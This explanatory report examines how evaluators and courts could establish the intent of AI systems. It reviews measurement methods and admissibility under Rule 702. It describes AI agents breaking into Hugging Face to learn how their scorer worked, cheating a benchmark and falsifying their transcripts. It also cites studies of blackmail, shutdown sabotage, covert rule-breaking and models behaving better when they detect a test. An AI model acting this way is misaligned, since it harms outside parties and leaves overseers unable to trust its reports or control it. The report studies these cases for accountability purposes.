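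He illustrates the difference with a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to claim the insurance. The bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, so the first probability, that the passengers will die, is also 1.5%. The second probability, that they will die if his plan succeeds, is 100%, because he gets the money only if the plane explodes. The man therefore obliquely intends the deaths for any threshold below 100%. The jury direction in *Woollin* does not clearly reach this result, because death was not virtually certain when he planted the bomb. A Law Commission proposal did, because its test was what the person knew would happen if he succeeded in his purpose.

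The threshold C is a legal choice. "Virtually certain" has no official number, and Ashton does not supply one. The probabilities must also be the agent's own estimates. If police had sold the man a fake bomb that he believed might work, his intent would be the same, even though the real chance of an explosion was zero.

Ashton thinks algorithms may be easier to judge than people on this point. One trial judge told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off", but an investigator can look inside a program. This helps when the program calculates the probability of each result before it acts, but some programs don't. A model-free reinforcement learning agent, for example, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation and has no model of what will happen next.

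*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that model-free RL agents can act intentionally without explicit planning. People do many things out of habit, without planning each one, and we still call those actions intentional. The paper cites a legal definition that requires only that the agent wanted a result, believed that its action might bring it about, and acted because of that belief. This is a good reason not to require explicit planning for direct intent. The argument is weaker for oblique intent, which requires the agent to have predicted a side effect that played no part in its reasons.

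### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, take a different approach. They measure how close an agent came to making an outcome as likely as it could. This requires three probabilities for the same situation: the lowest chance of the outcome that the agent could have achieved, the highest, and the chance that its actual way of acting produced. The intention quotient is where the actual chance lies between the other two:

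ρ = (P_actual − P_lowest) / (P_highest − P_lowest)

For example, suppose a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian. The safest driving would leave a 5% chance of a collision and the most dangerous a 65% chance. The car's actual driving makes the chance 59%:

ρ = (0.59 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9

The gap of 0.60 in the denominator is the "scope of agency", or how much the car could influence the outcome. Suppose the car then hits ice, and the chance of a collision is between 60% and 62% whatever it does. The quotient at that moment is weak evidence of what the car was aiming at, so the method weights each moment by its scope. If the quotient on the ice is 0, the weighted average is (0.60 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0) / 0.62, or about 0.87, whereas a simple average would be a misleading 0.45.

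Investigators choose an upper and a lower threshold for the quotient and a minimum for the scope. If the scope is large enough, a quotient above the upper threshold counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and one below the lower threshold counts as evidence against it. In all other cases, the method generates similar scenarios, such as one in which the pedestrian was visible earlier, and averages the results until it reaches a conclusion or a limit the user has set. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, presents the measure as a way to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system causes unintended harm.

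A quotient of 0.9 means that the car drove much as it would have if it had been trying to hit the pedestrian, not that there is a 90% chance it intended to. In the example of Bob's fire, his quotient for destroying Alice's car is 1 if nothing else he could do would be as likely to destroy it, even though he regretted the damage. A high quotient therefore can't distinguish an aim from a side effect, and a low one can't rule out an aim, because a car that was trying to hit someone might be bad at it.

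The result also depends on which alternatives the investigators include. Cano Córdoba and colleagues would leave out unreasonable ones, such as a car that stops when nobody is nearby. This is sensible, but lawyers could dispute which alternatives are unreasonable. If the most dangerous alternative were steering straight at the pedestrian, with a 95% chance of a collision, the same car would have a quotient of only 0.6 (0.54 / 0.90).

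### Two questions for a car

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called soid that works more like cross-examination. An investigator asks what a program would have done in situations that never occurred, and soid works out the answer from the program's code.

In their example, a self-driving car enters a junction without the right of way. It has detected that another car is signalling a right turn, but the other car goes straight on and they collide. A reasonable car might have done this because it relied on the signal. An impatient car would have gone regardless of the risk. A pathological car might have been looking for an opportunity to crash, perhaps for insurance fraud. Two questions separate them:

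| Type of car | Could a different turn signal have made it wait? | If it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

In the second situation, the pathological car waits to tempt the other driver into crossing in front of it. Judson and colleagues note that the same verbal explanation, that going straight would probably not cause a crash, would fit both this car and the reasonable one. The counterfactual questions are therefore more informative than a plausible account of the car's reasoning.

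The tool translates the code into logical statements, which another program checks. It can cover a range of situations at once, such as every position of the other car within a certain distance, while an ordinary test covers one at a time. It also analyses the complete software, so it can find errors outside the decision-making part. In a second example, the decision model is correct, but the program misjudges a patient's health risk because it uses other software incorrectly.

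The logical guarantee applies to the answers, but the labels are the investigator's interpretation. Two yes-or-no questions can distinguish only between explanations that someone has thought of. A car for which both answers were "yes" would fit none of the three descriptions, and a car with a programming error that made it stop for no reason might look pathological. Judson and colleagues consider a label such as "reckless" only a start. They describe how to use it as a policy question for the legal or other accountability process to decide.

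### The Functional Intentionality Test

Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test averages a system's scores for purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without a prompt), persistence and coherence. An average below 1 is level 0, from 1 to just under 2 is level 1, from 2 to just under 3 is level 2, from 3 to just under 3.6 is level 3, and 3.6 or above is level 4. In their hypothetical example, a system that drafts contracts and revises them with little supervision scores about 3.0. They suggest that a lawyer should approve important clauses at that level.

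Averaging can hide the characteristic that matters most to a court. A system that scored 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and reach level 3, even though it could not have oblique intent because it foresees nothing. A system that scored 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else would get the same average.

The larger problem is that the formula has no term for a particular outcome. A high score would mean that the server agent generally pursues goals in an organised way, but it would not show whether the agent entered the server on purpose. The test is therefore better suited to its intended use, setting the level of oversight, though its lack of validation is a problem there too. Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet shown that different people would give a system the same scores, the boundaries between levels are provisional, and a system might behave differently under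 evaluation than in use.

### Which level of intent, and which systems?

The methods provide evidence about different mental states, and some require more access to the system than evaluators of a large language model are likely to have.

| Method | Legal level it could inform | Use on large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues' guaranteed outcome | Purpose or direct intent, including the steps towards a goal | Practical, by changing the prompt or the task |
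| Ashton's oblique intent | Knowledge or oblique intent | Difficult, because it needs the model's own predictions |
| Intention quotient of Cano Córdoba and colleagues | Some support for purpose, but it cannot exclude a side effect | Only for small tasks with a known set of possible actions |
| soid, by Judson and colleagues | Helps separate purpose, recklessness and reasonable care | The questions are practical, but the logical guarantee probably is not |
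| Functional Intentionality Test of Chiappetta and Mahari | None for a particular outcome | Possible in principle, but not validated |

The guaranteed-outcome test is the best of these methods for identifying purpose because it can distinguish Bob's interest in the money from his indifference to the car. It also needs no access to the model's code. The intention quotient could support it where evaluators can calculate the highest and lowest probabilities of an outcome. They can do this for a simulated junction, which has a limited number of positions and speeds. Nobody can list everything that a language model with a web browser might do, so its highest and lowest chances of entering a server would be guesses.

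Showing knowledge requires evidence of what the system predicted. Evaluators can ask a language model to estimate how likely a side effect is, but its answer may not be the prediction that guided its action, if there was one. They can also vary the warning signs and check whether the model takes more care when the signs are stronger. If it does, it can use the information, which is some evidence of foresight. If its behavior doesn't change, it may have failed to predict the risk, or it may have predicted the risk and acted anyway. The law treats these two cases very differently.

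The same difficulty affects recklessness, which also depends on awareness of the risk. The impatient car in the soid example ignored the turn signal, but a car that had never learned what turn signals mean would produce the same two answers. Negligence is easier to assess because it does not depend on what the system foresaw. A court can compare the system's behaviour with a standard of reasonable care, so an intent evaluation adds little.

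The guaranteed-outcome test is also harder to apply to language models, because small changes in wording can change their answers for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Evaluators have to decide what counts as a real change in behaviour. Ward and colleagues looked for a difference in meaning between GPT-4's answers, which requires judgement. The server case is more straightforward because the logs record whether the agent entered, so evaluators who disagree about its motives can still agree on how often it did.

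## How good is the evidence on the intent of current AI systems?

There is strong evidence that current AI systems sometimes take actions nobody authorised. The evidence about why is weaker, because most tests measure how often a behaviour occurs and few check whether the system was aiming at a particular outcome. The fullest evidence about motive comes from METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It gives a fairly clear picture of what many of the agents were trying to achieve, but that picture is based largely on what the agents wrote as they worked, and the investigators could not rerun the main model to check it.

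### What recent tests measured

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the limits of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The whole environment was simulated, and Astra ran without OpenAI's usual filters against cyber misuse. AISI's figures measure propensity, or how often a model behaves in a given way, and would be the same whether Astra had misread the limits of its task or had understood and ignored them.

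*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) tested for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. These actions were a stand-in for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer does not want. The study included 26 evaluations in more than 180 settings. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time, which fell to 0.4% after it was trained to reason about rules against such behaviour. This was also a propensity test, although someone has to judge purpose before calling an action "covert" or a bad score "deliberate".

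Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) came closer to testing intent. In one fictional scenario, a model that handled a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In a control experiment with no threat of replacement and no conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the models behaved safely. This suggests that the threat or the conflict was a reason for the misconduct. But the researchers had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the 96% rate is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

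The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 cases outside such tests in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, some by faking results or hiding what they had done. These cases show that agents sometimes behave this way without a scenario designed to provoke it. The list cannot be used to calculate how often this happens, because it leaves out runs in which nothing went wrong. The article calls the agents' actions deliberate, but a count of incidents cannot establish why the agents acted as they did.

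### Human words for machine behaviour

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) argues that research on AI scheming is repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. Ape researchers reported striking anecdotes about animals that seemed to combine signs meaningfully. Herbert Terrace, who had trained a chimpanzee called Nim, then studied video recordings and concluded that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming researchers likewise attribute human traits too readily, rely too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. A sentence such as "the model lied to protect itself" includes an explanation of the model's behavior, even though it reads as a description.

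Evaluators disagree about why some models resist shutdown in tests. Google DeepMind's tests suggested that ambiguous instructions explained Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour better than self-preservation did. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, from the evaluators who ran the original tests, reports that some models still sabotaged the shutdown mechanism when explicitly told not to, in one case in 97% of runs. Ambiguity about whether shutdown was allowed cannot easily explain that result. But a model may still put the task first if nobody has told it which instruction matters more, so the result is better evidence of disobedience than of a wish to survive.

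Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face hack, answers the broader criticism on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ajeya Cotra*). She accepts that AI systems' drives are in many ways alien to ours. But developers first train these systems to imitate human writing, which gives them human concepts. They then reward the systems for completing difficult tasks, which produces software that pursues goals creatively. The agents she studied researched the system that would grade their work, considered several theories of how it operated, and made backup plans. She thinks it would be silly to describe this without mentioning goals.

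Her argument is a good defence of words such as "goal" and "plan" in their functional sense, but a weaker one of "altruism", which she uses for agents that risked failing their own tasks to help others. Her interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that earlier training might have rewarded agents as a group, in which case helping another agent would have been part of doing well. An expert witness could avoid this dispute by reporting what the helping agents gave up and what the others gained.

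### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave better when it thinks evaluators are watching. Schoen and colleagues found that models often mentioned in their chains of thought that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers want). They also varied the models' awareness of being tested and showed that it reduced covert actions. They therefore could not rule out that part of the fall from 13% to 0.4% happened because the trained model was better at spotting tests.

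In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, and 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. This difference is only a correlation, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written. A model already inclined to refuse might have been more likely to call the situation a test. But both studies suggest that a low rate of misconduct in a test the model can recognise may underestimate the rate in real use.

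The Hugging Face agents knew that their work would be scored and were trying to get a good score, so being in an evaluation did not make them behave better. Patel asked why they cared about the score, since a model's parameters do not change during an evaluation. Cotra replied that a model that tried hard only during training would be useless to customers, so its developer would have kept training it until the effort carried over to other settings. On this view, the effect of evaluation awareness depends on what the model thinks the test rewards. A model may behave unusually well if it thinks someone is checking its honesty, and unusually badly if it thinks only its score matters.

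### Does the chain of thought show why a model acted?

A chain of thought can be an incomplete record of a model's reasons for its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

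METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) gives a more encouraging result for hints that are harder to use. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a hint, its chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice that it had done so. The two findings are compatible because a model can copy a suggested answer without writing anything about it, but cannot easily carry out a long calculation or a plan with many steps without writing down some of the work.

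A chain of thought is better evidence that a model was working on a complicated plan than of why it made a simple choice. If an agent writes several pages about how its work will be marked and then acts on its conclusions, the marking system very probably influenced what it did. If it writes a single line giving two reasons for joining an attack, that line is weak evidence of which reason mattered more, or whether either did. The best check is whether the agent's later actions fit the reason it gave.

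### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30–40% of the target programs, the specified flaw cannot be used to get the flag, which means many agents had tasks they could not complete honestly.

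OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of these took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. METR estimates that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which doesn't explain why they departed from their instructions.

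Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Their 91-page report came out the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

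### From stealing answers to understanding the scorer

In August METR concluded that the agents' attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the agents' work. The first reports had said that the agents attacked to steal solutions to their tasks. The Decoder gave that motive in July, after OpenAI had admitted that its models were responsible. It was a reasonable guess, since the agents were taking a test and Hugging Face hosts data that might have included answers.

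The order of events is the best evidence for the new explanation, because an agent that already had its answer had no need to steal it. Within four hours of setting up the message board on 8 July, the agents had found and confirmed a general way to work out the flag for any task. They did not begin attacking Hugging Face's systems in large numbers until 11 July.

The agents kept going because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not obtained its flag through the specified flaw. They had concluded this from the research paper that introduced ExploitGym. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead they spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find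 records showing how the scorer worked. An investigator who knew how OpenAI's scorer worked could not have explained this behavior without also knowing what the agents believed about it.

METR also had an AI model classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their chains of thought for joining the attack. These agents all joined in the peak hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could give more than one reason.

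| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

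When the AI model had to assign each agent one main reason, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. It also found the two reasons hard to separate, since an agent might look for records of earlier attempts to learn how the scorer had marked them. The original account therefore had some basis but was incomplete.

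The order of events was like an accidental version of the guaranteed-outcome test that Ward and colleagues proposed. If the agents had wanted only the flags, they should have stopped searching once they had them, but they did not. The test was less informative for some newcomers, who avoided looking at the flag because they thought that seeing it would disqualify them. If their task was possible, a stolen solution that used the specified flaw could still have been valuable to them. The evidence against the theft explanation is therefore strongest for agents that already knew their flag or had concluded that their task was impossible.

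One agent's behaviour provides a further check. A leading organiser of the cheating, which called itself PHASEONE (plus a number that OpenAI redacted), hoped that Hugging Face might be hosting the programs the agents had to attack. It sent other agents to look for a connection. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if its stated reason was its real one. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

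Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agent that made one of the main breakthroughs wrote that old records might contain "novel exploration" and that it could "help broader ecosystem". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared such agents to people who join a riot because one is already going on, and Cotra partly agreed. Saying that "the agents intended to learn about the scorer" would be accurate for many of them but too specific for others. To decide why a particular agent acted, a court would need to look at that agent's transcript.

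Under both the original and the revised account of the agents' motive, getting into Hugging Face's systems was a step towards a better score, so agents with either motive functionally intended to get in. The difference would matter more under a rule that depends on whether they meant to take something or deceive someone. Even then, the agents were usually deceiving an automated scorer, and a court might treat fooling a program differently from fooling a person.

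### Did the agents know they had no permission?

METR found good evidence that misunderstood instructions are unlikely to explain the agents' attack on Hugging Face as a whole. The instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of its task, but it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, so a few agents may have been confused.

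Some agents acted on this knowledge. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen login details but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and checked with the other agents first. The agent that had found the first working login details for Hugging Face vetoed the email because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. These cases suggest that the agents could recognise a limit and sometimes respect it. More often they recognised it and carried on, including one that gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it".

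Almost none of the agents thought of telling a human. METR had an AI model search all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it, none of which went ahead. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others wrote that there was nobody to tell. Cotra points out that they had internet access by then and could have sent an email.

This would be strong evidence of knowledge in a human, but here it is evidence about the agents, not the company. Fortune reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. What its staff should have noticed is a separate question and depends partly on earlier events. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

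### Habit, aim and the number of agents

Training may explain part of the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in certain situations, which could be why they followed one another's requests so readily. According to Cotra, OpenAI's report suggests that training had also directly rewarded some attempts to break out of test environments. Patel compared such a habit to a smoker's craving for a cigarette, in that an agent could look for internet access whenever it had the chance, without any further purpose.

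Cotra answers that training could not have rewarded the whole plan, because no agent in training had attacked Hugging Face or had time for multi-day projects. The agents had to combine old habits with new planning. This is a convincing reason to reject habit as the full explanation. It also means that habit and intent can both be part of the explanation, just as a burglar who learned to pick locks as a child may still pick one in order to steal.

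Cotra is less sure what triggered the behaviour. Patel thought that a task about hacking might have primed the agents to hack. Cotra thinks the impossible tasks mattered more, partly because OpenAI described an agent that also broke out of its test environment and cheated when a biology task lacked a necessary tool. The investigators could not test either idea because that would have required running the main model on different tasks.

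More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the message board before and during the attack joined it. The attackers were still a small percentage of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, most of which never found the board. Neither percentage measures this model's general propensity to join an attack, so an expert who cites one should say which group it describes. The 700 attackers also didn't decide independently, because they were mostly copies of one model and were reading one another's messages.

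### How far can the records be trusted?

METR's understanding changed with each of its three visits, mainly because it received more data. OpenAI had originally planned only one visit, lasting two days. During that visit the investigators started with about 80 transcripts, then received about 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They felt unable to draw confident conclusions. On the second visit they took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. This check, which OpenAI later repeated on a larger sample, showed that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

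OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, some of which METR already had. The investigators repeated the check with 100 messages and found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the probable source of six more. An investigator with only the first set could easily have described a smaller and simpler incident. A lawyer who receives a selection of transcripts from a developer should ask how the developer chose them and whether anyone has tested the selection this way.

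The larger set of transcripts also helped answer the kind of objection Summerfield and colleagues raise. The agents sent each other messages such as "HOLD" and "VETO", and Cotra says that before the third visit the investigators did not know whether these words had any effect or were "some sort of weird play-acting". With nearly all the transcripts, they could see which agent had sent an instruction, which had read it and what the reader did next. In many cases the agents obeyed. METR's comparison showed that the agents' words meant at least as much as they seemed to, unlike Terrace's video recordings, which had shown that Nim's signs meant less than his trainers thought.

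#### Falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain false records of what an agent did. The agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one action when they had taken another. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler falsification. The agents also tried to erase earlier parts of their records, apparently without success during the period METR studied.

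The chains of thought were more reliable than the records of actions in this respect. METR searched for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning and found none. Agents wrote openly about trying to falsify records, which is how the investigators could tell that some records were false. METR does not know why the agents assumed that the scorer would ignore their reasoning. An agent that expected someone to read its chain of thought might write something different, so the same method may not work next time.

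These records are useful evidence of purpose. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in changing their transcripts, and in the cases METR examined, their stated purpose was always to fool the scorer. The evidence is that they were trying to pass a test, so it would be a mistake to assume that they wanted to hide information from investigators or a court, as people who destroy documents usually do.

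#### AI tools as investigators

Most of the transcripts were far too long for anyone to read in six days, and many contained millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). METR therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. METR estimates that this work cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits. Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It once missed a large amount of data, and another time reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

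Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. One attacking agent used stolen login details to propose a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second copy of Sol to review the case, the second copy suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents had approved the change.

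METR saw no sign that Sol was lying, but could not rule it out. Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, so Sol was helping to investigate its own copies. If Sol was lenient, its findings of misconduct are still fairly reliable. But METR also reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and a lenient analyst could have produced this result by overlooking evidence. METR mentions the further risk that Sol exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

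#### What the investigators could not examine

METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including what the agents' reasoning was and whether they had concealed their actions. The agreement did not cover three matters that would help establish intent: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The agreed period ended on 13 July, but agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems over the following days.

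The day before it reached this agreement, METR listed what a thorough investigation would need, as The Decoder reported. The table compares that list with what the investigators had.

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for 7–13 July, after three visits |
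| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| To search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreement |
| To retrain a model without parts of the data and compare the results | Not done |

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It allowed the investigators to quote no more than thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, so they had to paraphrase others. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it admits that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions. It stands by its findings. OpenAI used METR's work in its own analysis, so OpenAI's account is not an independent check on those findings.

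Lack of access to the main model is the most serious limit on what evaluators can learn about its motive. An evaluator with access could give new agents the same tasks in a sealed copy of the test environment. Some agents would read a note explaining that the scorer checked only the flag, and others would read an irrelevant note of the same length. If the first group submitted their flags and stopped while the second looked for information about the scorer, METR's explanation would have experimental support. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to research, but the experiment may still be possible if the company allows it.

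## Would a court admit evaluation findings as reliable evidence?

A US federal court would probably admit a well-documented finding about what an AI system can do if the evaluators tested the right version under conditions close to those in the dispute. A finding that the system was aiming at an outcome is harder to admit, mainly because nobody yet knows how often such findings are wrong. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is the main test when an expert presents either finding.

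### What Rule 702 requires

The side that calls an expert must convince the judge that four things are more likely than not true:

1. the expert's specialised knowledge will help the trier of fact;
2. the testimony is based on enough facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods; and
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The "more likely than not" standard predates December 2023, when it was added to the text of the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the amendment as a response to courts that had treated these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. If the evaluators in the server case had run the agent only five times, some judges would once have let the jury decide how much that mattered. Now the judge must first decide whether five runs are enough data, and the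 jury hears the expert only if they are. In June 2026, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure approved for public comment a similar sentence for Rule 104(a), which covers preliminary rulings on evidence in general (*Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules*, 2026).

Judges usually assess reliability with the factors the Supreme Court set out in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended this approach to engineers and other technical experts, and let judges choose the factors that suit the subject. Courts in New York and some other states still rely mainly on general acceptance, so a new kind of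 evaluation would be harder to use there.

Judges who want technical help can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which is not binding. Its fourth edition, published at the end of 2025, added a guide to AI.

### Testing and error rates

A capability finding does well on the first factor. If an evaluator says the agent can use a stray password to enter a server, another team can set up the same task and see whether the agent gets in.

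An intent finding can also meet this requirement, but only if it makes a prediction that could prove wrong. For example, if the agent entered the server to get the prices, it should mostly stay out when the prices are already in its folder. Ward and colleagues' guaranteed-outcome test checks whether it does. The defence has no way to disprove a finding that "the agent has a high level of intentionality", because that finding predicts nothing about the server.

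Error rates separate the two kinds of finding more sharply. When the agent enters the server in 280 of 400 runs, the evaluators can calculate how far chance might have moved the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) ≈ 0.023

About two standard errors on either side of 70% gives a range from 65.5% to 74.5%, which accounts only for random variation between independent runs. A faulty scoring program could introduce much larger errors, but the evaluators can measure those too by comparing a sample of its scores with the server's logs. A failed capability test is harder to defend as evidence that a model lacks the capability, because nobody can calculate the chance that better prompts or tools would have produced a success.

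An intent finding cannot be checked against logs. The best substitute is to train a model to have a known aim and see whether evaluators who have not been told the aim can identify it. Anthropic researchers did this in a 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Three of four teams found the aim, and the fourth had no access to the model's internal parameters or training data. Four teams are far too few to estimate an error rate, and an aim that researchers planted may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident. But a similar study with fifty models, half of them with no planted aim, would show a judge how often evaluators miss a planted aim and how often they report one where none was planted.

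A judge does not have to exclude an expert who has no error rate to report, since *Kumho Tire* lets judges give that factor less weight. The expert would then rely more on controls, such as the unrelated document in the server test, to show that the evaluators looked for other explanations.

### Review, acceptance and fit

Developers run capability evaluations before release, government institutes repeat some of them, and researchers publish many of the methods. But widespread use does not prove that experts consider a method reliable, and a defence lawyer would cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s criticism of current methods. The best answer is that this criticism applies most strongly to broad claims about how a system will behave in the world. An expert who testifies only that a particular agent entered a particular server in 280 of 400 runs needs much less support from other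 experts in the field.

Intent evaluations have little scientific acceptance. Researchers use several competing definitions of intent, and some, like Summerfield and colleagues, doubt that the field has a clear theory of what it is looking for. An expert could reduce this problem by relying on the older, more general principle that changing one condition at a time shows which condition matters. Experimental scientists accept that principle, even if they have never agreed on what it means for software to intend something.

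Expert evidence must also fit the dispute, meaning it must help answer a question in the case. In an example from the *Daubert* opinion, an expert on the phases of the moon could help a jury decide whether a night was dark, but not whether someone behaved irrationally because the moon was full. In the server case, a capability finding fits a dispute over whether a human intruder was responsible, but not one over what the manager knew.

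A court can also exclude test results when the test differs too much from real use. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony because the gap between their data and their opinion was too great. Capability evaluators often make their tests differ from real use on purpose, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's usual cyber filters. Such results are good evidence of what the underlying model can do, but poor evidence about a released product whose filters were switched on.

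A judge can admit one part of an expert's testimony and exclude another. In the server case, most likely the jury would hear that entries fell from 280 to 8 once the agent had the prices, and the lawyers would argue about whether the expert may testify to anything more.

### Which system did the evaluators test?

A judge has to know that the tested system matches the one in the dispute. Developers update hosted models, sometimes without changing the product's name, and a deployer can quickly change the agent's instructions, tools or filters. An evaluator therefore needs the configuration from the day of the incident. If only a later version is available, testing it may show little about how the system in the dispute behaved.

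Sometimes no version of a model is available to outside evaluators, as with the main model from the Hugging Face attack. If a company expects a lawsuit and still deletes a model that it should have kept, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers lost electronic information in general, lets a judge order measures to repair the harm. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the information before telling jurors to assume it was unfavourable to the company. A developer might reasonably argue that it had no duty to store a model it retired long before anyone complained.

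Access is a problem even when the model still exists, because the developer usually controls it. Rule 34 of the same civil rules lets one party ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" another party's electronic material, and a judge can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the results. The server's owner could use this rule against the company that ran the agent. If that company only rented the model, the owner would also need to subpoena the developer, which could object that the request was too burdensome. The developer, meanwhile, can test its own model as often as it likes. If only one side could run the system, a judge has good reason to ask for more access before deciding whether the tests are reliable.

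### Which prompts must the other side see?

Because results vary between runs, a lawyer can make a rare event look normal. If the agent enters the server in only 3% of runs, someone who runs the test 100 times has a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of recording at least one entry to play to the jury. The recording would be genuine, but jurors could not judge how typical it was without knowing about the other runs.

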